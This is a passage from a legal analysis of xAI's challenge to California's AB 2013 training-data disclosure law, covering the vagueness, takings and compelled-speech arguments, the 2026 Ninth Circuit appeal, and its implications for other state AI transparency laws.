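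### Topics beyond the twelve

The summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. xAI argued that a developer could therefore cover all twelve and still break the law by leaving out a topic it doesn't list. It said the open-ended wording invites arbitrary enforcement, quoting *Kashem v. Barr* (2019).

*Kashem* is an odd case for xAI to cite, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to the criteria for putting people on the federal no-fly list. The court held that the criteria were not too vague merely because they didn't specify which factors officials should consider.

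Bernal applied the same principle to AB 2013. He reasoned that if a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete list probably is too. The comparison isn't exact, because factors guide an official making a decision, whereas AB 2013's topics tell a company what it has to publish, and a company that omits something required has violated the law.

The practical danger seems small, however. California has not suggested that xAI must address any topic the statute does not mention. If the state penalised xAI for omitting one, the company could argue, as the broadcasters did in *Fox*, that it had no notice.

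### Training data and development data

AB 2013 first requires documentation about the data used "to train" a system, then a summary of the datasets "used in the development" of the system. xAI says developers use far more datasets in development than in training.

Suppose Alder bought a collection of radio transcripts, trained a small experimental model on it, saw no improvement and didn't use the transcripts to train its chatbot. They arguably still played a part in the chatbot's development. Under the broader reading, Alder would have to cover them in its summary, and a rival might learn which experiments weren't worth repeating.

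Bernal didn't decide which reading is right. He wrote that the answer would require more evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the two terms. Evidence from engineers would help with industry usage, but xAI could fairly object to needing more evidence of legislators' intent, since the bill's history is public and judges routinely interpret statutes without a trial.

"Development" probably means only training, because the summary is part of the documentation about data used "to train" the system. The statute defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, so "development" may just be a looser word for the same activities. But no court has confirmed this reading, and developers have to publish the documentation in the meantime.

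### Licensed models and the as-applied challenge

xAI also asked who has to report when one company licenses a system from another, or adapts it and builds it into its own product. Bernal could leave this open because he treated the vagueness claim as an as-applied challenge, and xAI had not alleged that it has any such systems. The company's motion had also attacked the law on its face, but it may have narrowed its position in its February reply or at the hearing. If it didn't, it could argue on appeal that he overlooked half the claim.

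That would help xAI with licensed models but would help little with its main objection. Every developer, including xAI, has to write a high-level summary, so xAI can attack that term in either kind of challenge. In the children's privacy case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a law can be challenged on its face when vagueness "permeates the text". xAI would have to show that AB 2013 is unclear throughout, but several of its topics are clear. For example, almost any developer can understand a question about whether it bought or licensed data.

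Because Bernal's ruling is as-applied, it also leaves other companies' objections open. A firm that sells a medical chatbot built on an open model could bring its own case and raise the question that xAI couldn't. xAI might have a stronger claim after an enforcement action, when it could point to a particular demand and argue that the statute gave no notice of it.

### How vagueness affects the trade-secret claim

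xAI's vagueness and takings claims are difficult to combine. To show that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, the company has to establish that the law requires it to publish them. To show that the law is too vague, it argues that nobody can tell what the law requires.

| If AB 2013 requires | Takings claim | Vagueness claim | California's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad categories | Weak, because few secrets are at risk | Weak once the state or a court confirms this reading | It can defend the law as modest, but consumers learn less |
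| Named suppliers and proportions | Stronger, if xAI proves these are secret | Weak if the requirement is clear | It can no longer say that a high-level answer is enough |
| An amount of detail that nobody can determine | Uncertain | Strong | It has to explain how developers are supposed to comply |

xAI may make alternative arguments in its lawsuit. But to get a preliminary injunction, it has to show that a claim will probably succeed, and its own doubts about the law's meaning make its takings claim less likely to succeed. In one part of its motion, xAI said AB 2013 "would compel" it to disclose critical details about its datasets, but in its takings argument it said only that the law appears to do so.

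California hasn't been entirely consistent either. It told Bernal that the law doesn't require developers to disclose trade secrets and gives them enough guidance, but it declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, according to PPC Land. If the law is clear, the attorney general should be able to say whether xAI's one-page summary complies.

The state could respond that prosecutors don't normally approve a company's paperwork in advance, and that xAI's summary has defects unrelated to secrets. But whether developers must name their suppliers is a general question about the law, and neither response explains why California can't answer it.

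xAI argued in its February reply that the state's defense confirmed the law's invalidity, according to MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law*. On appeal, the state's supporters have described a simple duty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says AB 2013 asks only what kinds of data a developer used and where they came from. "Where did it come from?" is the question on which the two sides disagree, however, since both "the Internet" and a list of 500 websites would answer it.

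Even a clear statement from the state's lawyers might not fully protect xAI. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a federal court must consider an enforcement agency's narrow reading of a law when someone challenges the law on its face. But in *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Supreme Court warned against treating a state attorney general's reading as authoritative if it doesn't bind state courts or local prosecutors. Some local prosecutors can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and one might read "sources or owners" more strictly than Bonta does.

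### Guidance and amendments

Official guidance could settle most of these questions. In January 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the attorney general had issued none, and Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026) also found no guidance on how much detail a summary needs. AB 2013 doesn't direct any agency to write regulations. Coverage of the appeal mentions no later guidance and no pending bill to amend the law's definitions.

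A page of guidance could specify which unit developers should use for data points (as the European Commission's form does), whether they may describe sources by category, and whether they should include datasets they tried and rejected. Legislators could also add definitions to the statute, and those definitions would bind courts and local prosecutors as well as the attorney general.

Either step would weaken xAI's vagueness claim, but a rule requiring the company to name its suppliers would give it a specific disclosure to challenge as a taking.

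## The appeal and its effect on other AI disclosure laws

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17, 2026, thirteen days after Judge Bernal's ruling (No. 26-1591). It did not have to wait for a final judgment, as parties normally do, because federal law allows immediate appeals of orders that grant or refuse an injunction.

### The written arguments

xAI filed its opening brief on May 14. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company again argued all three of its claims.

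California responded on July 15 that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from, according to Popular AI. Mentioning bias could hurt the state's case. Bernal had rejected xAI's accusation of viewpoint discrimination partly because the talk of bias came from a labour group and not from the state, but xAI can now cite the state's own brief. The damage is probably small, since telling people where bias might come from is not the same as ordering a company to change its model's answers.

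The main outside briefs followed about a week later. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed one with 28 scholars and groups, who according to Transformer range from free-speech scholars to child safety groups. The brief argues that the court's reasoning, "not merely its result", will determine what AI laws the Constitution allows. That is right, because California could win this appeal in a way that makes other disclosure laws harder to defend.

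xAI's reply, dated September 4, went further than its January motion on trade secrets. The company said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI. If that is true, California can't answer the takings claim by saying that a summary may be general. But xAI had already published a partial account in its California summary, and a more informative one in Europe. It would need to explain what a rival learned from them, or what else a general answer would reveal.

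### How the court reviews a denied injunction

An appeals court decides whether the district judge abused his discretion in ruling on the injunction, not whether it would have granted the injunction itself. A judge abuses his discretion if he applies the wrong legal rule or relies on a clearly mistaken view of the facts. The appeals court doesn't defer to him on questions of law.

xAI's best chance on appeal is its speech claim. Whether a training-data summary is commercial speech, and which test applies to it, are mostly legal questions, so the appeals judges are free to disagree with Judge Bernal. His finding that xAI never identified a trade secret is harder to overturn because it depends on what the company put in its complaint and declarations.

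The ruling's effect depends partly on its form. A published opinion binds district judges throughout the Ninth Circuit and later three-judge panels. The court also decides many appeals in short unpublished memorandums, which bind nobody outside the case. If the judges decide a pure question of law, Bernal must follow their decision when the case returns to him. Their view of the evidence would bind him much less, since both sides could submit more evidence.

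### The hearing

The Ninth Circuit heard argument in Pasadena on November 18 before Judges Johnnie Rawlinson, Smith and Danielle Forrest. The court has two judges named Smith. If the one on the panel was Milan Smith, xAI was asking him to extend his own opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media decision that the company relies on most.

Rawlinson asked whether citizens might reasonably want to know what goes into AI models. xAI had already accepted something close to this in its March brief to the Supreme Court, where it wrote that the government and consumers "may well want to know" how companies train their models. xAI argues that this doesn't matter because the First Amendment protects its choice to stay silent. Whether the judges can accept that argument depends on which test they apply. A reasonable wish for information about a product does much to justify a required disclosure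 under *Zauderer*, but very little under strict scrutiny.

Popular AI, citing Reuters, reports that Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI has been raising this issue since March, when it told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case, has no limiting principle.

Existing cases set some limits. *Stolfi* concerns information about a particular product, *X Corp.* protects a company's opinions on contentious subjects, and a state needs a better reason than curiosity to require disclosure.

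None of these limits settles how much factual detail about a product a state can require. If California may ask for the kinds of data in Grok, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also ask for the proportion of each kind or the name of every supplier. The question is harder for California because AB 2013's list of topics is open-ended. The state's most natural answer is that the burden has to stay reasonable, but courts would then have to decide what is reasonable for each law.

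Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, because judges often test the side they expect to support. CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of 2026, but the court has no deadline.

### What the judges could decide

| Ruling | AB 2013 | Other disclosure laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirm because xAI's evidence is too thin | Stays in force, and xAI can try again with more evidence | Little change |
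| Affirm under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, and xAI's speech claim becomes very weak | Factual disclosures become much safer |
| Affirm under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force, but the state must justify it later in the case | States need a good justification for each law |
| Reverse because the summary isn't commercial speech | Probably blocked for xAI | Many public disclosure rules become open to attack |
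| Reverse on takings or vagueness | Blocked for xAI, at least in part | Laws without trade secret protection or clear terms are at risk |

A ruling based on the lack of evidence would be the easiest to write, because the appeals court would only need to hold that Bernal was entitled to wait for a fuller record. But other states would learn almost nothing from it, and xAI could object that the state carries the burden of proof under *Central Hudson*.

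If the judges applied *Zauderer*, they would confirm that its test covers factual disclosures about a product even when the company isn't advertising and hasn't misled anyone. Lawyers in later cases would then argue mainly about whether a disclosure is factual and uncontroversial.

The *Central Hudson* test would leave more room for challenges. Transformer reports concern that even this intermediate test gives companies a stronger basis for suing, and perhaps for delaying laws. It is unclear how much stronger that basis would be, because the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement under the same test, relying partly on common sense.

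A reversal on commercial speech would be the most damaging for California, but a three-judge panel can't overrule *Stolfi*. To reverse, the judges would have to distinguish it, perhaps by holding that prices are economic information and data sources aren't. They could confine such an opinion to AB 2013, but supporters of other laws worry that they could write one broad enough to cover any statement a company wouldn't make in an advertisement.

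The judges could also block only the two topics about purpose, which are closest to the explanations that the court rejected in *X Corp.*, and leave the other ten in force. California courts generally allow this if the remaining parts still make sense alone, and a numbered list is easy to divide. xAI would gain little from such a ruling, because it would still have to disclose the sources and sizes of its datasets, which are among the topics it considers most revealing.

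Finally, the court could wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether to hear the drug industry's challenge to the Oregon law. The petition's second question, as SCOTUSblog summarises it, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. A ruling could therefore affect xAI's takings claim as well as its speech claim.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

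A broad ruling could affect state laws on the most advanced AI models. The usual examples are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

These laws require several kinds of speech, and a ruling on AB 2013 wouldn't affect them all equally.

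Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires are plainly factual. Before releasing a new frontier model, a covered developer must publish the model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Companies usually advertise these details anyway, so if the training data summary required by AB 2013 counts as commercial speech, these disclosures almost certainly do too.

The safety frameworks are harder to classify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk and what it will do in response, and must summarise its assessments of particular models. A statement that its safeguards are adequate is a judgement, unlike a statement that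 it collected data in 2024, which can be checked against its records.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect disclosures to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They also suggest that courts may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that explain how a product works and those that imply it is harmful. AB 2013 mostly requires the first kind, which is legally safer, while a safety framework is closer to the second because its whole subject is harm.

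The most worrying precedent for SB 53 is a 2024 decision on California's children's privacy law, which the Ninth Circuit later found too vague in part. The law required online businesses to report how their services might harm children and how they would reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges objected to making businesses give opinions on children's exposure to harmful content and act to limit it.

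California's climate disclosure laws raise a similar problem. At the Ninth Circuit's hearing on them in January 2026, the judges tried to distinguish standardised data from narrative that depends on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A frontier safety framework looks more like the narrative reports on climate risk. The court had already blocked the requirement to publish those reports during the appeal.

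SB 53 still has good defenses. The children's law concerned harmful content, so it pushed businesses towards censoring what other people had written, whereas SB 53 mostly concerns physical harm and financial damage. Developers also describe their approach in their own words, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so in its framework. *X Corp.* did not rule out state laws that require companies to publish their existing policies, but xAI could reply that SB 53 makes a company write the policy as well as publish it, and on a subject the state chose.

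The disclosures AB 2013 requires are easier to defend, but SB 53 might have a better chance under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, while helping consumers choose between chatbots probably isn't.

Some AI disclosure laws also require reports to the government. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts the reports from public records requests. New York's deadline is 72 hours. xAI's attempt to distinguish *Stolfi* would help protect these rules, because xAI treats reports to an agency as less objectionable than statements to the public.

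But confidentiality isn't a complete defense. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports required by the children's privacy law, even though they were also confidential and went to the attorney general only on request. The content of a required report probably matters more than who reads it. An incident report mainly records that something happened, but SB 53 also requires confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and those summaries depend much more on judgement.

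Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028. Giving an auditor access to records is mainly conduct rather than speech, so a free-speech ruling in xAI's favor would threaten the audit requirement less than the rest of the law.

xAI's other two claims are less of a threat to these laws. Transformer reports that a ruling for xAI on takings or vagueness could invalidate AB 2013 but would probably do less damage elsewhere. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which answers most of the takings claim, and it defines its main terms.

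### Whether the case could undo AI transparency laws

Transformer called the suit a threat to AI transparency laws across the United States. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance" and that the case could remove that floor. But both he and Chris MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, expected California to win. MacKenzie compared the case to an existential risk, in that a loss for California was unlikely but would have very serious consequences.

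The concern is a reasonable description of the worst outcome. If the Ninth Circuit held that only speech proposing a transaction is commercial, a developer could immediately challenge SB 53 in the same court. Challengers could also use the same reasoning against many disclosure laws outside AI.

But the worst outcome is less likely than the warnings may suggest. The panel is bound by both *Stolfi* and *CTIA*, the decision on mobile phone notices, and both are hard to reconcile with xAI's view. An injunction would also protect only xAI, since the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts probably can't issue orders protecting everyone a policy affects. The order blocking California's climate-risk law gave relief to thousands of companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*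 (2025), but business associations had brought that case. Other developers could cite xAI's victory, but they would have to file their own lawsuits.

The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001). It applied *Zauderer* even though the labels weren't meant to correct misleading advertising. That ruling would help New York defend the RAISE Act's factual disclosure requirements.

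In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that required shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court considered the sticker an opinion about a game's content and applied strict scrutiny. Developers could cite that case against any part of Illinois's SB 315 that requires developers to publish a risk judgement, whatever happens to AB 2013.

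Lawsuits can weaken disclosure laws even when companies lose. Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws stop and start unpredictably while models become more capable. This has not happened to AB 2013, which no court has suspended so far. The more likely effect is that legislators will require less disclosure. That may sometimes be sensible, since Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to sustain.

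### xAI's cases in Colorado and Minnesota

xAI has sued over two other state AI laws since its appeal began. It challenged Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. That law, which was then due to take effect on June 30, concerns discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Among other duties, it required developers to publish a statement on how they manage the risk of discrimination. Under the distinction between facts and judgements, that is harder to defend than a list of data sources.

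The Minnesota case concerns a ban on "nudification" technology, not a disclosure law. This technology creates realistic images of people's intimate parts that weren't in the original picture, and the state set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes the ban as the first of its kind in the country. xAI argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful material.

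AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* covers the case up to September. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law took effect. The judge refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling didn't address whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

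The ban's present status is less certain. *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, October 6, 2026) reports that xAI had blocked it. An appeals court could have blocked it after the September ruling, but the article doesn't identify a court. It also implies that the law never took effect, which conflicts with the case record.

The Minnesota judge's reasoning would be a problem for xAI in California. xAI sued fifteen months after Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, and asked for an injunction only after the law had taken effect. Such a delay suggests that the harm isn't urgent, so the Ninth Circuit could treat the delay as another reason to affirm. xAI would answer that the law compels it to speak, and so injures it again, each time it releases a model. The Ninth Circuit has given delay less weight when an injury is continuing.

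### Federal action against state AI laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on December 11, 2025, eighteen days before xAI sued over AB 2013. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI makes a very similar claim about AB 2013.

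In August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in the Minnesota case (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). No similar filing appears in published accounts of the AB 2013 appeal.

A bipartisan group in the House has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers of high-impact models must disclose, including where their training data comes from and whether they collect data from users. A federal law could settle conflicts between state rules, but xAI could still make its main argument against it, because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

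The most important federal filing for AB 2013 may be in the Oregon drug-pricing case, where the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views in June. An administration that opposes state AI laws might favor xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech. But federal agencies enforce rules on food labels, drug warnings and reports to investors, and that definition would make many of those rules harder to defend.
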